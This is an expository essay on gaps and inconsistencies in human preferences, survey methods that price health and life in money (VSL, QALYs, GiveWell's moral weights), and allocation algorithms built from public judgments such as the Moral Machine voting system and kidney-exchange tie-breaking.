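Participants clearly distinguished gaps in their preferences from indifference. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "I don't know". Participants also answered "I don't know" for gambles whose payoffs differed more than those of gambles they ranked equal. It is less clear that "I don't know" always meant a gap. In another treatment, with hidden amounts and deliberately complicated arithmetic, 76% of participants chose it at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people use the option honestly, but it also shows that people use it when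 they can't work out what a gamble pays.

Gaps in people's preferences could come from their tastes or from uncertainty about the odds, so the researchers asked participants how sure they were of the chance of a verb. Of those who were unsure, 43% reported gaps, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The researchers then told about 300 new people the exact odds, and 37% still reported at least one gap. Most of the incompleteness therefore seems to come from how people weigh risk against reward, which more information about the odds doesn't settle. This kind of gap is closer to Ana's case, though the gambles involved only money.

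Nielsen and Rigotti's review of other experiments shows that the measured rate of indecision depends heavily on the method. About 10% of people displayed indecision in two early studies where the experimenter then chose for them, and 35% paid a small fee to postpone a choice between headsets. When people could mark the rows of a price list where they were unsure, 87% did so. Gaps in people's preferences are evidently common, but these experiments don't provide a single estimate of how common.

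### What forced answers hide

Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also answered the same questions without the options of indifference and "I don't know". Where they had earlier stated a strict preference, they reversed it 14% of the time. Counting these reversals as hidden gaps in preferences, the researchers find incompleteness in 98% of participants. This is weak evidence, because if every answer had a 14% chance of changing through carelessness alone, almost everyone would reverse at least one of more than 40 preferences. Reversals were concentrated in the questions where other people answered "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. This is stronger evidence, but questions that are merely difficult would produce the same pattern.

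Forced answers were also less consistent. They violated transitivity in 4% of cases, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences when people could decline to rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that preference data for AI systems usually force a choice in the same way, which can make a fully rational person look irrational. A system given only the forced answers may treat the inconsistency as error and average it out.

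On the other hand, forced choices can look orderly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalyzed data on 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets at changing prices. Only 20 made choices that were perfectly consistent with maximizing a utility function. But for at least 68% of the people, shrinking each budget by less than a tenth would have removed every inconsistency. A system could learn a useful utility function from choices like these.

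A record of consistent choices still can't show that a person has complete preferences. Wang notes that the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, assumes completeness. Someone with no settled view who always buys equal amounts of each asset would pass the consistency test perfectly. The tradeoff rate fitted to their choices would then come from a habit for dealing with gaps in their preferences. It might predict their next choice well and still be a poor measure of how much the goods matter to them.

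*Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered experiment that in effect randomized people's first choices between money lotteries. It did not find that picking a lottery made people like it more. This weakens the worry that a system that forces people to choose could create the preferences it then records.

### Choosing one thing and pricing another higher

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff, such as a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their choices and their prices ranked the bets differently. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to discredit the finding but reproduced it in 1979.

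Suppose someone prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $4, but chooses the safer one. They are then indifferent between the riskier bet and $5, prefer $5 to $4, are indifferent between $4 and the safer bet, and prefer the safer bet to the riskier one. These preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them.

Amos Tversky and colleagues found a similar conflict over lives and money in 1988. One road safety program would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths a year, and another would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of people chose the program with fewer deaths. Others saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two programs equally good. Nearly all of their answers implied that the cheaper program was better. The safer program saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most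 people's choices therefore imply that they value a life at more than this, while nearly all the filled-in figures imply less, so a system's estimate would depend on which kind of answer it learned from.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats such disagreements as a sign that people have no clear preference. If Ana has no fixed price for a healthy back between $10,000 and $40,000, one method might well produce $15,000 and another $35,000. But a reversal can also occur when one of the methods distorts a settled preference. For example, someone pricing a bet may start from the $16 prize and not adjust far enough for the odds.

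An analyst can avoid the conflict by counting only choices, as R. Duncan Luce did, or only prices. That produces a single rate, but the people haven't said which method reflects their preferences. A more cautious system would ask for both and treat the two results as the ends of a range until it had evidence that one was mistaken. Stated prices have biases, but the choices here aren't obviously more trustworthy.

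### Refusing to trade

Some people refuse to name any rate at which they would trade one good for another. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called a value protected if the person holding it says no amount of another good, such as money, could make up for losing it. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people may condemn others just for considering such a trade. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy or on other hospital needs. They thought less of a director who deliberated at length, even if he then saved the boy.

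Someone who would not give up a life for any sum has a definite preference at every price, unlike Ana, who prefers neither job. If a system assumes that everyone has a finite rate, its estimate of this person's rate rises with each refusal at a higher price. If nine people value something at $1 million and a tenth would not trade it for any sum, the group has no finite mean, although its median is still $1 million. The tenth person's refusal would therefore override everyone else if the system used the mean, and change nothing if it used the median.

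Taking the refusals literally would mean giving life absolute priority, as the driving score does for collisions. Even a tiny chance of saving a life would then outweigh any amount of every other good, and few people live that way. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often relax protected values after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm is small or unlikely. People who refuse may therefore be following a rule against buying and selling certain things, rather than placing infinite value on them. A system could respect such a rule by not proposing the trade, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on safety.

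### Which compromise people prefer

Experiments can also ask people how to combine the interests of different groups. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two methods. The utilitarian one adds up the groups' benefits. The other is contractualist, meaning that it looks for terms everyone could agree to, and it multiplies the benefits instead:

$$\text{sum} = \sum_a b_a u_a \qquad\qquad \text{product} = \prod_a u_a^{\,b_a}$$

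Here *u* is a group's benefit from a proposal and *b* is the group's size. Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and picked "the best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one case, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

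| | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The groups are equal in size, so the table leaves out the weights. The sum favors proposal 2, and the product favors proposal 3.

When the two methods selected different proposals, most answers matched the product. With charts, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. With numbers alone, the shares were 54% and 17%. But people had trouble with the task without charts. When both methods selected the same proposal, only 42% chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The product also did better than both a rule based only on the worst-off group and a sum with a penalty for inequality.

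This is good evidence that people don't want a system to add up raw amounts, but weaker evidence against utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Moore and colleagues note that the product ranks proposals in the same order as a sum of logarithms. Someone who thinks the first $51 off a bill helps a patient more than the next $50 could therefore choose proposal 3 on utilitarian grounds. Asking for a "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gave every group a share.

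The product depends on the benchmark from which savings are measured. If every group in the table saved another $100 under each proposal, proposal 2 would win, even though the differences between the proposals would stay the same. Participants had a natural benchmark, which was no change in the cost of a visit, but a system dividing a whole budget may not have one.

The researchers gave the same problems to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, the strongest model, favored the product even more than people did. But when both methods agreed on problems like the one in the table, it beat guessing only if its instructions described the product. On problems with randomly drawn numbers, it beat guessing in every condition. Smaller models were closer to chance. All of these models are now old, so the result is better evidence of the need to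 test a system's compromises than of what current models would choose.

The sum and the product seldom favor different answers in existing data. Moore and colleagues found that they did so in about 1.5% of nearly 99,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that weighs the values for and against an action, and in fewer than 1% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about accidents with self-driving cars. But even a small share can be a large number of decisions when automated systems make them.

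### Whether better preferences would be complete

Someone who favors informed or laundered preferences could reply that people in these experiments were rushed, faced unfamiliar gambles, and had little at stake. With full information and time to think, they might settle on definite tradeoff rates. Cettolin and Riedl's results partly support this, since information about the urn would have closed the gaps there. Nielsen and Rigotti's results count against it, because people who knew the exact odds reported gaps almost as often. Neither experiment gave people weeks to reflect or experience of living with their choices, and either might still close some gaps.

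But an analyst would also need a way to tell which answers to correct. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested three ways of finding choices that a better decision process might change. They checked whether people understood the facts of the choice, asked how confident people were, and looked at whether people behaved the same way in a similar task where that behavior is plainly a mistake. Checking understanding missed many errors in tasks without risk, where the researchers knew the right answer.

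The last two methods gave conflicting results about the caution many people show even when only small sums are at stake. The method based on similar tasks classed this caution as an error, while the one based on people's confidence classed the lack of it as an error. An analyst could therefore correct the same person's attitude to risk in opposite directions, depending on the method.

Confidence is an especially poor guide to gaps in people's preferences. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because the outcome is uncertain, the options are nearly equal for them, or they aren't sure what they ought to want. If an analyst discarded every low-confidence answer as a mistake, the remaining preferences would look more settled, partly because the answers most likely to reveal a gap would be gone.

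## Surveys that price health in money

Governments have priced health for decades, even though people's preferences are incomplete. A road agency that decides how much to spend on crash barriers puts a price on preventing deaths, even if no one states it. Decancq and Schokkaert (2014) warn in *Beyond GDP* that unstated tradeoffs shift with public opinion and lobbying. An agency may then give up income for slightly better health in one decision and accept much worse health for a little more income in another. Economists therefore try to measure the price by surveying the public. The results are useful, but they depend on many decisions that the respondents did not make.

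### Turning answers into a rate

In *contingent valuation*, interviewers ask people how much they would pay for a described improvement. If someone would give up $50 a month to be free of back pain, that answer gives their rate directly. Many people find such open questions hard, so researchers often name a price and ask for a yes or no, as in a referendum. They vary the price at random and fit a curve to the share who say yes at each price. If 80% accept at $20, half at $50 and 20% at $100, the median respondent would pay $50. However, yes-or-no answers give researchers very little information about any one person. Da Costa and colleagues recount that in 1993 an expert panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow judged that careful contingent valuation studies could serve as a starting point for assessing environmental damage in court. One member later wrote that the panel had reached this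 conclusion reluctantly.

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, such as cost, waiting time and chance of recovery. Researchers assume that each option has a utility, for example

$$U = \beta_h \cdot \text{health} + \beta_m \cdot \text{money} + \text{random error}$$

and find the coefficients that best fit the choices. The rate of exchange is $\beta_h / \beta_m$. If a unit of health adds 0.6 to utility and $1,000 adds 0.2, people would on average give up $3,000 for a unit of health. Such a model treats someone who has a preferential gap, and picks at random, as nearly indifferent.

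*Life-satisfaction regressions* estimate tradeoffs without asking people about them directly. Researchers use surveys in which people rate their lives, and estimate how the ratings vary with income and health. If an extra $10,000 a year goes with 0.2 more points and a chronic illness goes with 0.6 fewer, the illness counts as equivalent to losing $30,000 a year. Errors in either estimate distort the result. If people with cheerful temperaments tend to earn more, for instance, income may look more important than it is. People who have got used to an illness may also report little loss, so using satisfaction scores to estimate equivalent income can bring back the problem of adaptation that the measure was meant to reduce.

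### What French respondents would pay for a healthy year

*Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care* (Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues) tested contingent valuation as a way to measure equivalent income in a pilot survey in Marseilles. *Fairness in cost-benefit analysis* (Samson, Schokkaert and colleagues, 2015) used a larger survey, representative of France, in which interviewers questioned 3,331 people face to face in November and December 2009. Respondents went through a list of 45 diseases and rated their health over the past year from 0 (death) to 100 (the best possible). They then said whether they would have preferred to have had no health problems that year but a lower income. Those who said yes named the most monthly income they would have given up.

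The average answer was €69.9 a month, about 5% of average income. Subtracting it from average income gives a mean equivalent income of about €1,272 a month. People with high blood pressure would have paid €86.9 on average, and people without it €62.2. Those with high blood pressure who had also had cardiovascular disease in the past year would have paid €142.7. We should expect this pattern if the answers reflect real preferences, because sicker people have more to gain.

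The low overall willingness to pay is harder to interpret. Among people without high blood pressure, 47% would have paid nothing. Samson and colleagues suggest it was low because many respondents had modest incomes and fairly good health, and because the question left out the risk of dying and anxiety about future health.

The researchers counted a refusal to pay as a true zero if people said that they were already too poor to give anything up, or that other parts of life mattered more to them. They removed people who said that it was not their duty to pay for better health, or that the question was too difficult. After they also dropped incomplete answers, 2,413 people remained.

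Someone with a preferential gap might well answer "too difficult", so the remaining sample can't show how many people lack a rate. The true zeros are also a problem, because if a sick person is too poor to pay anything, their equivalent income equals their actual income, as if the illness had not made them worse off.

Each respondent supplied only two points on an indifference curve: their actual life, and an equally good life with full health and less money. To predict the effects of a treatment, the researchers needed the rest of the curve. They pooled everyone's answers and let the curves vary only with age and sex. Two men of the same age, income and health are therefore predicted to trade money for health at the same rate, even if one cares far more about his health. The simulations use group averages, although equivalent income was attractive mainly because it used each person's own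 tradeoffs.

### The value of a statistical life

Many official prices concern the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life (VSL):

$$VSL = \frac{\text{willingness to pay}}{\text{reduction in risk}} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}$$

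The name is misleading. The figure values reductions in risk and not life as such, according to guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It does not mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $10 million.

Researchers can also estimate it from behavior. If workers take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death only when it pays $1,000 more, the estimate is again $10 million. Da Costa and colleagues cite an average of $13.5 million from a review of studies of behavior, and $10.3 million from a review of surveys.

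### Official prices

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as the base year. Officials choose this figure, using evidence about people's preferences to set its rough size. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety affects which jobs people take and which products they buy. But the rise from $9.1 million in 2012 comes from a formula that scales the old figure by growth in prices and real incomes, without any new measurement of preferences. For the 2023 value of $13.2 million, the FAA told analysts to test their conclusions with figures from $7.9 million to $18.5 million.

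Officials also decide which survey findings to use. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18 in some of its calculations, to $26 million. It based the doubling on surveys, including some of parents. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the doubling relied on only four studies, that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday, and that other agencies use a single value. These are reasonable doubts about doubling, but they don't show that people value children's and adults' safety equally, so the single value is a policy choice.

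In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their cost to the public health service. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less. How much less can be based on people's preferences. If someone finds life with a condition exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, a year with the condition scores 0.8.

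The price of a QALY, however, comes from policy. NICE now uses a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), the British government agreed to the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. NICE needed a direction from the health secretary to apply the increase, which it says is meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy. For treatments of very rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000.

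NICE argues that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. That is a good defense of the price as policy, but an AI system would be mistaken to read £30,000 as the British public's own valuation of a healthy year.

### Asking aid recipients

GiveWell, an American organization that recommends charities, has to compare programs that prevent deaths with programs that give poor families cash. For years it relied on the median judgment of its own staff. *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes how GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organization, to survey people like those the charities serve.

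*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,820 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya. Their average consumption was about $751 a year after adjustment for local prices. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would prevent five of those deaths. They asked how much respondents would pay for it, in installments over the ten years. Those who passed a test of basic probability offered $393 on average. Dividing this by 0.005, the reduction in each person's risk of death, gives about $78,600 per life.

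The same people then took the role of a decision-maker for their community. In one question, program A would save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while program B would save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten families. Anyone who picks A values saving one more child at more than $5,000 in grants. Interviewers varied the number of families to see when people would switch. On average, people valued saving a child under five at about 91 grants, or $91,100. Other questions compared lives at different ages.

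The two methods gave very different results. The table adjusts for local prices, which raises the $91,100 to about $229,000.

| Value of a life | From willingness to pay | From choices as a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Child under 5 | $93,029 | $228,755 |
| Child aged 5–18 | $76,562 | $180,716 |
| Adult under 40 | $83,715 | $25,163 |
| Adult 40 or over | $71,744 | −$162,416 |

The number is negative because many respondents chose to save the younger group in every question, and the statistical model could fit this pattern only with a value below zero. The result does not mean that respondents wanted older people to die, and nobody in the follow-up interviews expressed that view.

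The two methods disagree partly because people are answering different questions. People paying for medicine think about their own money and their own family's safety, while people deciding for a village can also consider fairness, such as whether a child deserves the chance to grow up. This makes their choices more relevant to a donor, but the resulting rate no longer describes only how people trade goods in their own lives.

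GiveWell's staff had valued preventing a young child's death at 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The survey implied a ratio of 143 based on willingness to pay and 318 based on the community choices. Both results supported giving more weight to lives, and GiveWell did so, eventually settling on 100 for children and adults alike. It later adjusted the weights by age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell (2025) lists 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old, and calls its approach unsatisfactory. The aid recipients' answers influenced these weights but did not determine exact values such as 100 or 134.

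### How far to trust the answers

A VSL should not depend much on which small risk the survey asks about, so people should pay about twice as much to remove twice the risk. In Ghana and Kenya, people first asked about a risk reduction of 5 in 1,000 would pay $452 on average, while those first asked about 10 in 1,000 would pay $668. The implied value of a life therefore falls from about $90,000 to about $67,000. In earlier pilots, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay, which cuts the implied value to a fifteenth.

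Tight budgets may explain part of this, since $668 over ten years is about 9% of one person's yearly consumption. Misunderstanding probably explains more, since only about 34% of respondents knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000. Redfern and colleagues note that well-educated people make similar mistakes.

People may also say they would pay and then not pay. Da Costa and colleagues report, mostly from studies of the environment, that stated amounts are on average about twice what people actually pay, with a median ratio of 1.4. Some respondents forget their budgets or want to please the interviewer. Others may exaggerate deliberately because they expect the government to provide the good without collecting the money. Reminding people of the tendency to overstate helps only a little. An analyst can't correct for this by halving every answer, because surveys about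 the risk of death tend to give lower values than studies of behavior.

Behavior is also an imperfect standard. People in poor countries tend to pay little for preventive medicine. GiveWell observes that this could mean they care less about health than they say, or that they don't know how well the medicine works.

Answers also depend on whether a survey asks what people would pay for better health or the least they would take to put up with worse health, called their willingness to accept. A person who lives on $751 a year can't pay $10,000 for a cure, but could refuse $10,000 to become ill. Economists still debate the difference between the two measures, and the panel led by Arrow and Solow recommended asking about payment.

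A preferential gap would produce such a difference even without a tight budget. If Ana trades only when she clearly prefers the result, she will pay up to $10,000 a year to get rid of back pain but demand $40,000 to take it on. A survey that measures only what she would pay would record $10,000, the bottom of her range, as her price. It would also treat health as something she has to buy, which is a judgment about what people are entitled to.

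Refusals to trade may be the most serious problem. In the community choices, 38% of respondents across Ghana and Kenya always saved the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in grants. In Ghana the share was 52%, so even the median value there has no upper limit. The estimated value of a child's life was about 15 grants in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, but the Ghanaian estimate is too imprecise to mean much.

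Some of these people told interviewers that life is sacred and no amount of cash compares with it. Others doubted that the money would reach families or that families would use it well. Follow-up pilots in 2025, described in IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, tried clearer explanations, time to think and warnings about exaggeration. None of these made people's preferences more consistent, and about a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused any number of cash grants, much as in 2019.

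In the same project, nearly everyone also refused to give up a young woman's access to family planning for any amount of cash. It is hard to believe that so many people value this infinitely, so the question format probably encourages refusals. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* warns that taking the refusals at face value would greatly inflate the weight on preventing deaths. But dropping them, as the French researchers dropped people who objected to paying, would exclude anyone who sincerely rejects the trade.

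Still, the answers are informative. In Ghana and Kenya, 70% of respondents would pay more for the larger reduction in risk than for the smaller one, and people with higher consumption offered more. Such surveys can show which improvements people value most and provide evidence against a price that is far too low, but they aren't precise enough to choose between $70,000 and $90,000.

### One price for rich and poor

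Richer people can pay more for safety, so a government that used each person's own figure would spend more to protect rich neighborhoods than poor ones. Many people find this unfair, and agencies usually apply one average to everyone a rule protects. According to the notice in the Federal Register, a single value is also simpler. Agencies also have political reasons to avoid separate values. The notice cites the outcry over a 2003 analysis in which the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65.

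Using a single average may be fairer, but it still applies a weighting that does not come from people's preferences. Suppose half of the 10,000 people in the earlier example would pay $1,800 to remove the risk, and the other half, who are poorer, would pay $200. The average is still $1,000, so the official value is still $10 million. Calculated from each group's own answers, the value would be $18 million for the richer half and $2 million for the poorer half. Using $10 million for both multiplies the poorer group's payments by five and the richer group's by five-ninths, so a dollar that a poorer person would pay for safety counts nine times as much as a richer person's dollar.

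Using an average value doesn't always help the poor. Suppose a safety measure for the poorer group costs $500 per person, or $5 million for each death it prevents. It easily passes a cost-benefit test at the official value of $10 million. If taxpayers elsewhere cover the cost, the poorer group gains. But if its members have to pay through higher rents or fares, each of them spends $500 on something they value at $200, and is worse off by their own valuation. Giving them the $500 would help them more than spending it on the measure.

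Across countries, analysts often do adjust for income. Redfern and colleagues scale an American value of $9.4 million per life down to the incomes of the people in their survey. Under one common assumption, that the value falls faster than income, a life comes to about $14,000. If the value falls in proportion to income, the result is about $121,000. An analyst who lowers the value for poor Ghanaians but not for poor Americans is using two different weightings and needs a reason for the difference.

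Samson and colleagues make the weighting explicit. In their formula, the weight on a small gain in a person's equivalent income $y^*$ is

$$\text{weight} = (y^*)^{-\rho}$$

where ρ measures aversion to inequality. At zero, every euro counts the same. At one, a euro for someone with an equivalent income of €600 counts twice as much as a euro for someone with €1,200. The formula takes health into account as well as income, so a sick person can receive more weight than a healthy person who earns the same. Respondents' tradeoffs determine $y^*$, but they don't determine ρ, which Samson and colleagues call a value judgment. They report results for several values of it, so that readers can see how the choice affects the comparison of treatments.

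## Allocation algorithms built from public judgments

GiveWell's staff could read a survey and then decide how far to follow it. In the late 2010s, researchers built three systems that left less room for discretion. People compared pairs of cases, a statistical model turned their answers into weights or rankings, and an algorithm used these to decide whom a car should hit, which patient should get a kidney or where donated food should go. The appeal to autonomy supports following Ana's view of her own back, but it doesn't support following most of these respondents, because they were judging tradeoffs in other people's lives.

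### A vote on car crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do in 13 dilemmas per session. In one, the car can kill either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, which fell into three clusters with different preferences. Respondents preferred to save people over animals, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018), and MIT News reports that most would spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers.

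Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that makes such decisions itself:

1. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many athletes, doctors or dogs are among them.
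2. For each person, they estimated the feature weights that best explained that person's answers.
3. They averaged everyone's weights.
4. In an emergency, the car would multiply each outcome's features by the average weights, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

The car would do this only if it had no technical way out and the law did not settle the matter.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that Borda counting and most other common voting rules would all accept the outcome with the highest total, so a designer need not choose between them. However, the averaging has already settled the conflicts between voters before any of these rules is applied. Harsanyi's theorem left open how much each person should count, and this model gives more weight to people whose answers are more predictable. Suppose one voter spares the pedestrians 98% of the time, and two others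 spare the passengers 69% of the time. The first voter gets a weight of about 2.05 in favor of the pedestrians, and the other two get about 0.5 each in favor of the passengers. The average favors the pedestrians, although two of the three voters usually choose the passengers. The researchers chose the model for its simplicity, not as a view about who deserves more influence.

The averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. So averaging loses little, but the test doesn't show that the individual models describe real people. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, and in a simulation with ten features, even 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 84.3% of the time. The system was a proof of concept that its makers tested on computers rather than in cars.

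### Ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose organ they can't accept. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie. For example, one patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of the type B patients can swap, and standard software picks one arbitrarily.

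In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgments to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers which patient attributes an allocation policy morally should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health behavior such as diet and drug use, and general health. Age may have come first partly because the survey gave it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs.

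The researchers gave each patient a score *p*, fitted so that the chance of a respondent choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
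| 30 | five drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | one drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | one drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | five drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By this formula, about 60% of people would give the kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker rather than a 70-year-old light drinker, if both are otherwise healthy.

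The scores shouldn't be read as rates of exchange. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't make saving the young one worth nine times as much. If everyone preferred a patient of 40 to one of 41, even slightly, the ratio of the two patients' scores would have no upper limit.

Freedman and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem. Nobody had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another, so their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose among solutions that reach it. In five-year simulations, it matched about 62% of patients, the same as the standard algorithm, but patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match.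 When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. Only the order of the profiles mattered, so the public's judgments never determined how many patients of one kind were worth one of another. The researchers called the study a proof of concept and did not advocate using its weights in a real exchange.

### Models that vote on food donations

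For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organizations such as food pantries. The service has to trade equity against efficiency, for instance when the nearest pantry is not the neediest. A few dozen people took part, including donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this project, report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

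*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that when a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings, so a predictable voter has no more influence than anyone else. However, because Borda counting fails Arrow's independence condition, closing one pantry can change how the others rank. Suppose one stakeholder ranks five pantries X, U, V, Y, W and another ranks them Y, W, X, U, V. With four points for first place and none for last, X beats Y by 6 to 5. If U and V close for the day, Y beats X by 3 to 2, although nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. Averaging everyone's weights first, as the driving system does, prevents such reversals. Both methods have drawbacks, and the stakeholders did not choose between them when they answered comparisons.

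Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers built the system for a working service's matching algorithm, so it came closest of the three to real use. It is unclear whether the service later used the stakeholders' models to assign deliveries day to day.

### Asking the same question again

All three systems treated people's answers as evidence of views they would still hold later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by showing people pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, six of which appeared in every session, each time in a new layout. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, future working hours and weight.

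On three easy pairs, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided the respondents, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give two different answers about 24% of the time. Of the 52 respondents, 47 changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only a little more than the roughly 73% for models of two different people. Fitting error explains part of the disagreement between models of the same person, because even a simulated respondent who always followed one fixed rule produced models that agreed only 89% of the time.

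People changed their minds most when their own estimated weights made the two patients nearly equal. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the pairs that divided people, unusual answers took longer than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features.

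A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and least often when nearly every feature favored the same patient. The researchers used each person's answers to other questions to estimate how close a choice was, so the link between close calls and instability isn't just a result of measuring both from the same repeated answers. One standard kind of preference model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

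Both studies used laypeople with nothing at stake, and in the larger one, about two-thirds of the participants who passed the attention checks did not complete three valid sessions. Doctors or patients might give more consistent answers, but the systems of the 2010s also relied mostly on laypeople with nothing at stake.

### Noise, learning or no settled preference

Suppose a respondent chooses patient A in six sessions out of ten and patient B in the other four. There are at least three explanations:

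- The respondent prefers A and sometimes slips, because of tiredness or a lapse of attention. More answers would then reveal the real preference.
- The respondent chose B in the first four sessions, thought about it, and has chosen A ever since. The later answers are then the ones to follow.
- The respondent has no settled preference and picks whichever patient comes to seem slightly better that day. No number of answers will then reveal a preference.

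Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these ten answers would be the same in every case, with A's score 1.5 times B's.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor one explanation. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and taken shortcuts. The least steady participants kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, which could mean careful thought about each case, random answers or views that were still forming. The researchers conclude that people's choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that we need their reasons too.

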